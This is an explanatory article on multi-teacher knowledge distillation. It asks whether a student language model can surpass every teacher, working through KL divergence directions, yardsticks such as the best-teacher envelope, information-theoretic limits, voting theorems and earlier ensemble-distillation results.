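# Multi-teacher distillation: can a student model surpass all its teachers?

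## What is distillation, and what would count as surpassing every teacher?

In knowledge distillation, one machine learning model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its classical form in 2015. Engineers have since used it mostly for compression, because a small student that imitates a large model costs less to run. Multi-teacher distillation gives one student several teachers, for instance one that is good at mathematics and another that is good at programming. The student may then end up with a mix of abilities that none of its teachers has. Whether it can become better than all of them depends a good deal on what "better" means.

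### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability for the next token to "Paris" (an example from Fang, Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*). Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes a thousand predictions, each of which depends on all the tokens picked before it.

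Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers from which it computes its scores. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, each example supplies one "right" token per position, and training raises that token's probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program checks the result, and training makes successful answers more likely. In much recent work, the teachers are copies of a single pretrained model that researchers have fine-tuned on different subjects.

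### Learning from a teacher

An ordinary label for a photograph is one word, such as "cat", while a teacher gives a probability for each class. In an example from Fang, Lu and colleagues, the teacher gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. These probabilities are called soft labels, and they contain information that the single word doesn't, such as that the animal looks more like a fox than a rabbit. Trainers often flatten the distribution by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the four probabilities become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, so the unlikely classes count for more in training.

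The classical distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_S(y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign, and $y$ is the correct answer. The first term is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts. For text, the loss applies at every token of an answer. Many recipes for language models drop the first term, so the student learns only from the teacher.

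Distillation can also work without the teacher's probabilities. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes out answers and the student fine-tunes on them as if they were correct. As Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, this allows transfer through text alone, but the student loses the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. Those probabilities matter enough that the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Fang, Lu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones.

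KL divergence is not symmetric, so trainers have to choose a direction. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|p_S)$, weights each token by the teacher's probability. It heavily penalizes the student for neglecting tokens that are likely under the teacher, which pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's options. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\|p_T)$, weights each token by the student's probability and penalizes choosing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A student can keep this loss low by settling on one of the teacher's options and dropping the rest.

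Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens probability 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. One student gives each token a probability of one third. Another gives the first good token 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. Forward KL is lower for the first student (0.32 against 1.24), while reverse KL is lower for the second (0.58 against 0.68).

The choice between forward and reverse KL affects what the student learns from the teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL raises the student's entropy (the spread of its predictions) and reverse KL lowers it, whichever model wrote the training text. In one experiment in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student had to recall numbers from memory and combine them step by step. After training with reverse KL, it followed the procedure perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong,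 for example 0135 instead of 8135. With forward KL from the same teacher, it learned the right numbers. The formula makes this plausible, because reverse KL gives almost no weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability.

Distillation methods also differ in whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes it. The student gets good solutions to imitate but no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes, because the teacher's text does not contain them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every position. This trains the student on situations it will actually meet, but it requires generating new text throughout training and running the teacher on answers that may already have gone wrong.

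Practitioners usually pair on-policy text with reverse KL. Zhang (2026) explains in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that reverse KL is an average over the student's own outputs, so text from the student is the natural sample for it. This pairing is a convention, and Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the two choices independently in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They distilled Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best on-policy setting reached 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%. The direction of the divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72%. On-policy text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

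### Five yardsticks

Suppose two teachers and their student take a test in mathematics and a test in code.

| | Maths | Code | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher A | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Teacher B | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Student | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The student's average score is 58, against 45 for each teacher, but it beats neither teacher in that teacher's own subject. It would be fair to say either that the student surpassed its teachers or that it fell short of them. To avoid this ambiguity, we need to distinguish five standards of comparison.

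- The average teacher is the mean of the teachers' scores, 45 in the example. It is the easiest to beat, since one weak teacher drags it down.
- The best single teacher overall is the one with the highest mean across all tasks. Here the teachers tie, so it is also 45. This is the yardstick for someone who can deploy only one model.
- The best-teacher envelope takes the best teacher separately for each task, which gives 60 in maths and 60 in code. The student misses it by two points in each.
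- The teachers' ensemble lets all the teachers answer every question and averages their probabilities or takes a vote. It costs as many model runs as there are teachers.
- The student ceiling, as the term is used here, means the score the same student would reach if it trained on correct answers instead of the teachers' answers.

The ensemble's score can't be calculated from the table above, because it depends on which questions each teacher gets right. Teacher A answers 60 of 100 maths questions correctly and teacher B answers 30, so at least one of them is right on 60 questions if B's correct answers all fall among A's, and on 90 if none do. An ensemble may therefore score well above the envelope, particularly where voting cancels mistakes that the teachers don't share, or below it when a weak teacher outvotes a strong one.

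Comparing the student's score with the student ceiling shows how much the student loses through the teachers' errors. A score of 58 is excellent if the ceiling is 60 and poor if it is 85. The name "ceiling" is slightly misleading. Soft labels give the student more information per example than bare answers do, so a student with very good teachers could in principle exceed it.

The sections below report each result against these yardsticks, or against as many of them as the experimenters measured. Three experiments from 2026 show how much hangs on the choice:

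- Lu, Chen and Tang (2026), in *Beyond the Best Teacher*, trained four teachers from one model of 1.7 billion parameters, steering each new teacher towards problems the earlier ones had not mastered, and distilled all four into one student of the same size.
- Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists in tasks that mix images and text, such as reading documents and finding buttons on a screen.
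- Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, used three specialists of 1.5 billion parameters in maths, code and logic, and tested on nine benchmarks.

| | Average teacher | Best single teacher | Envelope | Student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues, seven maths contests | 15.9 | 16.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Chang and colleagues, five domains | 62.2 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 69.8 |
| Fang, Hong and colleagues, nine benchmarks | 49.1 | 51.6 | 53.6 | 54.4 |

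(The last row, and the average teacher in the second, are plain means of the published scores.)

All three students beat the best single teacher, but only the third beats the envelope. Compared with the best teacher for each of the seven contests, the student of Lu and colleagues tied on one and trailed on six. It beat the best single teacher by only about five correct answers in roughly 1,800 attempts, by my estimate from the published percentages. I would not put much weight on that lead alone, although a larger version with 4 billion parameters led by more, 22.0 against 20.6.

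Chang and colleagues' student scored below the specialist in four of five domains. It led in embodied understanding, which covers questions about acting in physical space, by 57.1 to 56.0. Re-evaluating the same model could shift a domain score by up to 0.7 points, so that lead is probably real but small.

Fang, Hong and colleagues use a scale on which the untrained student scores 0 and the envelope scores 1, and their student reached 1.05. It beat the best teacher on five of the nine benchmarks but did clearly worse on others, such as the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest (50.8 against 56.5). With three 7-billion-parameter teachers instead, their best student reached only 0.27. Passing the envelope is much easier when the teachers are no bigger than the student.

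The envelope picks the best teacher on each benchmark after the scores are known. Because each score is partly luck, the highest one tends to overestimate the teacher's ability, and a student that scores slightly below the envelope may be just as good. Picking the best teacher for each question instead of each benchmark increases the overestimate. On the 2023 edition of the AMC contest, Lu and colleagues' best teacher scored 53.4, picking the best teacher for each question gave 62.2, and the student scored 52.2. Some of the gap between the student and the question-by-question score is luck, and some is ability that the teachers had between them but the student did not learn.

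### Three meanings of "surpass"

A student can surpass its teachers by the same measure in quite different ways. The most modest is to combine abilities that no single teacher combined. The imaginary student with 58 in both subjects does this, as does Chang and colleagues' student. Such a student can be very useful even if it correctly answers no question that the right teacher would have missed.

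A stronger claim is that the student does a known task more reliably. Language models pick tokens partly at random, so a model may solve the same problem in three attempts out of ten. Average accuracy can therefore rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves old ones more often. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and reports the largest gains on problems that the model could already solve some of the time.

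*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports a more direct measurement, using a Qwen teacher of 8 billion parameters and three smaller students. For the largest student, in the mode without lengthy reasoning, distillation raised single-attempt accuracy from 43% to 55%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 to 48 attempts rose only from 74% to 79%. Across all the students, at most an eighth of the gain came from problems the student had never solved before training. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. Their student beat the best teacher on average accuracy, 20.8 against 19.2, but it solved 32.9% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 34.3% for the teacher with the widest coverage.

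The strongest claim is that the student solves problems that no teacher could solve. Showing this requires comparing results on each problem, not just average scores, and giving every teacher many attempts, because a teacher that solves a problem once in twenty tries on average will fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. The limited evidence is mixed. In *HuluOPD* (2026), which distils medical specialist models into small student models, 64% of one student's errors after training and 58% of another's were on questions that the teacher also got wrong, up from 38% and 35% before training. The students improved most where the teacher's lead was largest and did not improve where the teacher had no lead.

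Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, found something closer to the bold claim, using a single teacher and simulated household chores. Their Gemma student started at 16.5% success, climbed to 82.8% against the teacher's 68.9%, and fell back to 73.7% with further training. On chores that the teacher never completed in their evaluation, the student's success rate fell 22 points after the peak, so it must have been at least 22% at the peak. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the teacher's corrections repaired the student's weak decisions faster than they damaged the good ones it had made on its own. If so, the extra ability came partly from the student, and further imitation of the teacher reduced it.

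## Do the teachers' outputs set a limit on what the student can learn?

A student that trains only on its teachers' answers can learn about the truth only through those answers. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, states this formally. The theorem limits how much information the student can have about the truth, which is different from its score on a test. It also applies only when the student has no other source of information, which is rare in practice.

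### The data-processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. If $X$ is one of ten equally likely digits and $Y$ determines which one, the mutual information is $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

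Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to models that train on machine-written data. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained model. Suppose that training uses only $D$ and some random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples. Then $Z$ offers no further clue about $X$ to anyone who already has $D$, which in symbols is $I(X;Z\mid D)=0$. One can add up the information that $D$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $X$ in either order, and setting the two sums equal gives

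$$I(X;D) - I(X;Z) = I(X;D\mid Z) - I(X;Z\mid D)$$

Since $I(X;Z\mid D)$ is zero and $I(X;D\mid Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$. This bound holds for every network, loss function and training schedule. The random numbers don't raise it, because they are unrelated to the truth.

With several teachers, $D$ is the collection of all their answers. For two teachers,

$$I(X;T_1,T_2) = I(X;T_1) + I(X;T_2\mid T_1)$$

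so together they hold at least as much information as the better-informed one, and more if the other adds anything. The inequality therefore never confines a student to the level of its best teacher. It does imply that merging the answers before training can only lose information, because an average or a vote is itself a way of processing them.

Averaging the teachers' outputs can lose enough information to matter. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina that 31 doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. One network learned to predict the doctors' average opinion. Another learned to predict each doctor's grade separately, and then how much weight to give each prediction. The first had an error rate of 23.83%, and the second 20.58%. Doctors differ in reliability, and the average hides which of them gave which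 grade.

A student may also end up far below the limit. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes everything the teacher knows about the task from the part the student comes to share. A student can imitate its teacher closely and still share little of this knowledge if much of what it imitates is irrelevant to the task. The student's size matters too. According to *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the number of the teacher's internal features a student can hold is proportional to the width of its hidden layer, and longer training or a different loss function would not recover the rest.

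### Information and accuracy

If a teacher gets every yes/no question wrong, its answers contain complete information about the correct ones, because reversing them gives the truth, but a student that imitates this teacher scores zero. A student can also be far more accurate than the labels it learns from, which is the more useful case for distillation.

Guan and colleagues showed that a student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and changed each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the nine wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so that the network could not average out the noise by seeing the same image with several labels. A small network's test error was 1.01% with correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In the last case,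 the student classified about 92% of test images correctly after learning from a "teacher" that was right 20% of the time.

A network can learn the right digits from mostly wrong labels because the wrong labels are spread across the other digits. Among many similar images of a 7, about 20% are labeled 7 and about 9% are labeled as each of the other digits. The network has to give similar images similar predictions, so it learns to predict the most common label, which is the right one. The data-processing inequality still holds because it applies to the whole set of labels, while the 20% describes one label at a time. Each noisy label holds about 0.044 nats of information about the true digit, compared with 2.3 for a clean label. By that measure, 60,000 noisy labels hold as much information as about 1,148 clean ones, and Guan and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean labels to match the result.

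This holds only if the errors are random. Suppose a teacher labels every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4. The labels still contain all the information about the digits, and only about a fifth of them are wrong, but a student that learns them perfectly scores about 80%. More examples would only reinforce the swap. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between independent errors in language models, which cancel over many training steps, and systematic errors, which accumulate. The medical student models in HuluOPD seem closer to the systematic case, since they came to share more of their teacher's errors as they trained.

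The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages that contain an enemy's plans in full but help only someone who can decrypt them. If we count only the information that a learner with limited computing power can extract, computation can create information, and the inequality no longer holds.

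Mathematics is the extreme case. A well-posed problem already fixes its answer, so strictly speaking, a teacher's solution adds no information about that answer. It supplies reasoning that the student could not do, or would rarely do, by itself. The inequality sets no useful limit on such problems, since a student that reasons better than its teachers can find answers that none of them found.

### What the student brings, and what others can add

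The proof assumed that the model learns from $D$ alone. A pretrained student starts with knowledge of its own, from text that may differ from what its teachers read. If $Z_0$ is the student before distillation, $Z_1$ the student afterwards and $T$ the teachers' outputs, the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_1) \le I(X;Z_0) + I(X;T\mid Z_0)$$

The teachers only have to supply what the student lacks. This is consistent with an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in which a student succeeded on household chores that its teacher never completed.

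Training can even improve a model without any new information. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on text the models had written themselves, with no prompt, teacher or quality check. Some models improved, and their own text worked better than text from stronger models with different training. They conclude that the procedure amplifies abilities the models already had from pretraining. Li and colleagues, by contrast, argue that performance degrades when a model trains repeatedly on its own output with no outside signal. The inequality supports only part of that claim, because although the model's information about the task cannot increase, its accuracy can, at least for a while, if it learns to use the information it already has.

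The student's architecture matters as well. When a teacher has trained on the same labelled examples as the student, its soft labels contain nothing about the truth that the examples don't, yet distilled students usually do better than students trained on the original labels. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) treats this as surprising from a purely information-theoretic perspective. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, offer an explanation: some targets are easier than others for a particular network to learn. They measure the difficulty by

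$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y$$

where $Y$ lists the targets for the training examples and the matrix $K$ records how similarly the student treats each pair of inputs. The number is small when inputs that the student treats as similar have similar targets. Soft labels often have this property where the original labels are erratic.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' theorem bounds the student's error by the sum of the teacher's error, a penalty for fitting the teacher without enough confidence, a term that grows with the difficulty of the targets, and a term that shrinks as examples accumulate. If the teacher is accurate and its labels are much easier than the true ones, the student can do better than it would with the true labels, which would put it above the student ceiling. But the bound cannot guarantee that a student beats its teacher, because the sum includes the teacher's own error. The theorem was also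 proved for kernel classifiers, simpler models that only approximate the behaviour of neural networks. Fang, Lu and colleagues review a separate statistical explanation, which is that a probability is a steadier target than a single label. If 70% of similar cases are cats and the rest are foxes, a single label is "cat" or "fox" by chance, while a good teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 each time.

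New inputs are another source of information for the student. In the noisiest MNIST experiment, most of the labels were false, but the images were real, and the network learned from them which digits look alike. Unlabelled documents, photographs or program code can likewise contain information about the world that the teachers never saw, and a student can learn from it even when the teachers supply all the labels.

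A check of the results can add the most. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten. In ten attempts it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time, and a program that verifies answers can pick out the correct one. The student then trains on a correct solution although the teacher is usually wrong. If $S$ is the verdict of the check, the limit of Li and colleagues becomes

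$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D)$$

so the check helps to the extent that it reveals something about the truth that the data does not. Random sampling produces the candidates and the check selects among them, and neither is enough alone.

The check also has to stay independent of the model. In unpublished work, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements. They first let it infer the requirements, then repeatedly trained it on its own judgements. With each round, it judged the same answers more harshly, until it rejected nearly all of them.

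### Voting, and errors in common

Letting several teachers vote can remove some errors without any outside check. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If a question has one right and one wrong answer, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, then each extra pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right. With enough voters, this probability approaches certainty, because the share of correct votes settles at each voter's own accuracy, which is above half.

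Take five teachers that are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and more teachers would raise it further. Suppose that all five teachers are wrong on the same 15% of the questions, perhaps because the same false claim appears throughout their training text. To be right on 70% overall, each teacher must be right on 82.4% of the remaining questions. If their errors there are independent, the majority is right on 95.9% of them, or 81.5% of all questions.

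| Teachers voting | Independent errors | All fail together on 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | just under 85% |

With five teachers the difference is only about two points, which an experiment could easily miss. With 25 it is more than 13 points, and no number of such teachers gets past 85%. Good results from a small ensemble are therefore weak evidence that adding more teachers would keep improving them.

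Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that if all jurors see the same evidence and interpret it independently, then as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors removes mistakes of interpretation but cannot correct misleading evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), shared evidence, concepts and methods are enough to correlate votes even when people vote in secret. Teachers trained separately on much the same web pages are in a similar position. How much real models' errors overlap is an empirical question. One response to overlapping errors is boosting, which trains each new model with extra weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong.

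Even independent errors don't guarantee a gain. Suppose the five teachers are right 95% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 45% on the harder half, so that each again averages 70%. The majority is right 99.9% of the time on the easy questions but only 40.7% on the hard ones, which averages 70.3%. Adding more teachers eventually lowers overall accuracy towards 50%, because the majority becomes wrong on nearly every hard question. Condorcet's theorem can be relied on only if the teachers are better than chance on every kind of question, which is a much stronger requirement than being good on average.

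This calculation is too pessimistic for questions with many possible answers. If 45% of the teachers give the right number and the rest give assorted wrong ones, the right number is still the most common answer. A wrong number can be more common if the teachers tend to make the same mistake, as they might on a problem with a tempting shortcut.

Teachers of unequal accuracy cause a further problem. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right only 78.6% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The vote is more accurate than the average teacher, at 66%, but anyone who knew which teacher was best would do better to use that teacher alone.

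### Averaging the probabilities

When teachers provide probabilities, trainers can average them instead of counting votes. Let teacher $k$ give the correct answer $y$ the probability $p_k(y)$ and have the weight $w_k$, with weights that add up to one. The averaged probability is $q(y) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$. The log loss, $-\log q(y)$, measures its error in the same way as the first term of the classical distillation loss. Because the function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, Jensen's inequality gives

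$$-\log \sum_k w_k\,p_k(y) \;\le\; -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y)$$

The averaged prediction's loss is thus never higher than the average of the teachers' losses, and it is strictly lower whenever the teachers disagree about $y$. This requires no assumption about independence, but the guarantee is only relative to the average teacher.

Suppose teacher A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and teacher B gives it 0.3. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.6, with a loss of 0.51, which is lower than the mean loss but nearly five times A's. If A is better on every question, averaging in B always increases the loss compared with using A alone.

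If the teachers are specialists, the average of their outputs can beat each of them overall. Suppose B gives 0.9 and A gives 0.3 on a second question. Each teacher's mean loss over the two questions is now 0.65, while the average has a loss of 0.51 on both. The average still does worse than the better teacher on each question, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it.

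The guarantee does not hold for accuracy either. Suppose two teachers give the right answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05. Two of the three are right, but the third is so confident in the wrong answer that the average is 0.38, which makes the merged prediction wrong.

To do better than a fixed average, the trainer needs some sign of which teacher to trust on a given question. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights from example to example according to the entropy of each teacher's prediction. It also keeps the true labels in the training objective, so training can favour whichever teacher best explains the data. The labels are useful because a teacher's confidence may be misplaced, and because they add information from outside the teachers, which the data-processing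 inequality allows the student to use.

### A framework from January 2026

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, set out to give such methods a general mathematical basis. They state five axioms for any rule that merges the probabilities of several teachers:

- The result must be a valid probability distribution.
- No answer may drop to zero if every teacher gives it some probability.
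- Giving more weight to a teacher that favours an answer must raise that answer's probability.
- Small changes in the inputs must produce small changes in the result.
- Each teacher's temperature must have its usual effect.

A weighted average satisfies all five. According to Flouro and Chadwick, other rules do too, including the geometric mean (multiplying the probabilities and rescaling). They also prove that merging has several benefits.

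One theorem shows that averaging the teachers' outputs reduces variance. It treats each teacher's probability as a common signal plus its own noise, and assumes that the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated between teachers. For $K$ equally noisy teachers with equal weights, the variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/K$. But if all the teachers have learned the same false claim, that claim is part of the common signal, and averaging recovers it more cleanly. The theorem also compares the variance of the averaged output with the mean of the teachers' variances. If two teachers have variances of 1 and 9, an equal average has a variance of 2.5, which is better than their mean of 5 but worse than the less noisy teacher's 1.

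Flouro and Chadwick acknowledge that positively correlated errors reduce the benefit. With equal weights and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as teachers are added. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of teachers removes only half the variance, and five already remove 40%. They recommend teachers with different training data and architectures, which makes sense, though the theorem cannot tell a trainer how different any given teachers are.

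The paper's performance guarantee is the Jensen bound on log loss. One of its tables correctly describes this as a guarantee of exceeding the average teacher, but the paper also uses it to justify the claim that students of ensembles often outperform individual teachers. The bound justifies this only for teachers below the average and for specialists whose strengths happen to offset each other. It gives no general guarantee against the best single teacher, let alone the best-teacher envelope.

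Flouro and Chadwick also present a theorem that, for any merging rule that satisfies the axioms, the KL divergence from the merged probabilities to the student is at most the weighted sum of the divergences from the separate teachers. Their proof covers only the weighted average, and the claim fails for the geometric mean. For example, suppose two teachers with equal weights give the two possible answers probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), and the student gives them (0.01, 0.99). The geometric mean is about (0.91, 0.09). Its divergence to the student is 3.88, while the weighted sum of the teachers' divergences is 3.06.

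For the weighted average the theorem is true, but it has less practical meaning than they suggest. They advise trainers to use the merged target because it converges faster and avoids conflicting demands on the student. But the two losses are related by

$$\sum_k w_k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,p_S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_S) + \sum_k w_k\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k\,\|\,q)$$

and the last sum does not depend on the student. It measures how much the teachers disagree and stays constant during training. Both losses therefore push the student in exactly the same direction at every step.

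The framework's closest result to a student surpassing every teacher is about capacity. A sufficiently large network can reproduce the merged probabilities exactly on every training example, and Flouro and Chadwick infer from this that it could combine the teachers' abilities and potentially outperform each of them. They leave open how such a student would perform on new questions, but it was on new examples that the MNIST network was more accurate than its training labels. If it had reproduced those labels exactly, it would have given the wrong digit for 80% of the training images.

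## Did earlier students of several networks beat their teachers?

Long before anyone merged language models, researchers trained single networks on the outputs of several others, and some reported that the student beat all its teachers. The early work took two forms. In ensemble distillation, every teacher does the same task and the student learns from their averaged outputs. In knowledge amalgamation, the teachers cover different tasks or classes and the student learns all of them.

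### From compression to born-again networks

In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang trained one decision tree to match the combined predictions of many trees. Ten years later Cristian Buciluă and colleagues compressed an ensemble of neural networks into a single network to save memory and computing time. For that purpose, the student only had to match the ensemble.

In a 2015 experiment, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained ten speech-recognition networks of the same design from different random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and the ensemble of all ten classified 61.1%. A student of the same size as one teacher, trained on the ensemble's soft labels, reached 60.8%. It beat a typical teacher and recovered about 86% of the ensemble's gain, but was still slightly less accurate than the ensemble.

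In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave the student exactly the same architecture as its teacher instead of a smaller one. The student started from new random weights and trained on both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. These students made fewer errors than their teachers in classifying photographs and in language modelling. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, DenseNet students reached validation errors of 3.5% and 15.5%. Each student could then teach another. The gains levelled off after a few generations, but averaging the generations' predictions brought a further improvement.

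With only one teacher, the comparison here is with the best single teacher. That teacher was the same network as the student, trained on correct labels, so by beating it the student also passed the student ceiling. The teacher's probabilities must therefore have given the student something that the labels alone did not.

Furlanello and colleagues considered two candidates for what that was. During training, the push on the student's score for class $i$ is

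$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ the target. A correct label sets the target to 1 or 0, while a teacher might give 0.9 to the correct class and spread 0.1 over the wrong ones. The 0.1 could help through the information about resemblance that soft labels contain. Alternatively, the 0.9 could help because it works as a weight, so that examples on which the teacher is confident count for more.

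To separate the two explanations, they trained some students on the true labels alone, weighted by the teacher's confidence. They trained others on the teacher's probabilities, but shuffled those of the lower-ranked classes, which destroys the information about how classes resemble each other. They concluded that the teacher's outputs for its predicted class and for the other classes both affect the student.

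### Why one network can inherit an ensemble's accuracy

Wang and Yoon (2020) noted in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* that there was still no agreed theory of how distillation transfers knowledge. It was also unclear why ensembles of neural networks outperform their members. Networks that share an architecture, training procedure and training images, and differ only in their random starting weights, reach almost the same test accuracy, yet averaging their outputs raises it by several points. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed an explanation for this gain, and for the student's ability to inherit it, in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*.

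They assume that the data have a "multi-view structure", meaning that a class has several features and any one of them is enough to recognise it. For example, suppose the features of a car are wheels and headlights, and those of a cat are eyes and ears. Most photographs show both features of their class, but a small share, $\mu$, show only one, such as a photograph of a car from the front with its wheels hidden.

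A network starts from random weights, so by chance it responds a little more strongly to one of a car's features, say the wheels. Training amplifies this response until the network correctly classifies every photograph in which wheels are visible. Its loss on those photographs is then close to zero, and since training changes a network only in proportion to its remaining errors, further training on them does little to teach it headlights. There are too few photographs of cars without visible wheels to teach the network a new feature, so it memorises them from irrelevant details of each image.

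The network now fits its training images perfectly but still misclassifies some new ones. If a new photograph shows only one feature, there is about an even chance that the network never learned that feature. The error rate should therefore be about $\mu/2$, and the theorem bounds it between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$.

Another network, with different starting weights, may learn to detect headlights instead. The chance that none of ten networks learns to detect headlights is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. For a car without visible wheels, the networks that detect headlights all give "car" the highest score, while the others give nearly random outputs, so "car" has the highest average score. With enough networks, the ensemble's error is at most $0.01\mu$.

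On this account, distillation works because a student must learn more features to match soft labels than to match correct labels. Round headlights in one photograph of a car may look a little like a cat's eyes, and a pointed wing mirror in another may look a little like a cat's ear. An ensemble that detects both eyes and ears might give "cat" a probability of 10% in each case. The correct label is just "car", which a student can predict by detecting wheels. To reproduce the 10% for both photographs, it needs to detect eyes as well as ears. The student therefore learns the features that the ensemble's members had learned between them, and its error also falls to at most $0.01\mu$.

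The argument also explains born-again networks, because a born-again student is in effect a distilled ensemble of two. The student learns one feature from the teacher's soft labels and one because of its own random start. It misses a particular feature only if neither source leads to it, which happens one time in four, and the theorem gives an error of at most $0.26\mu$.

The proof covers two-layer networks on synthetic data with this structure. Allen-Zhu and Li use experiments to argue that real images and larger networks behave similarly. On synthetic data without multiple views, ensembles did not reliably help, and in one test a single network scored 93.9% and the ensemble 93.8%. The experiments also showed that the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. Ten networks trained jointly as one large network, with as many parameters as the ensemble, scored 73.2% on CIFAR-100 with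 one of the designs they tested, against 76.4% for a single network and 81.1% for an ensemble of separately trained networks.

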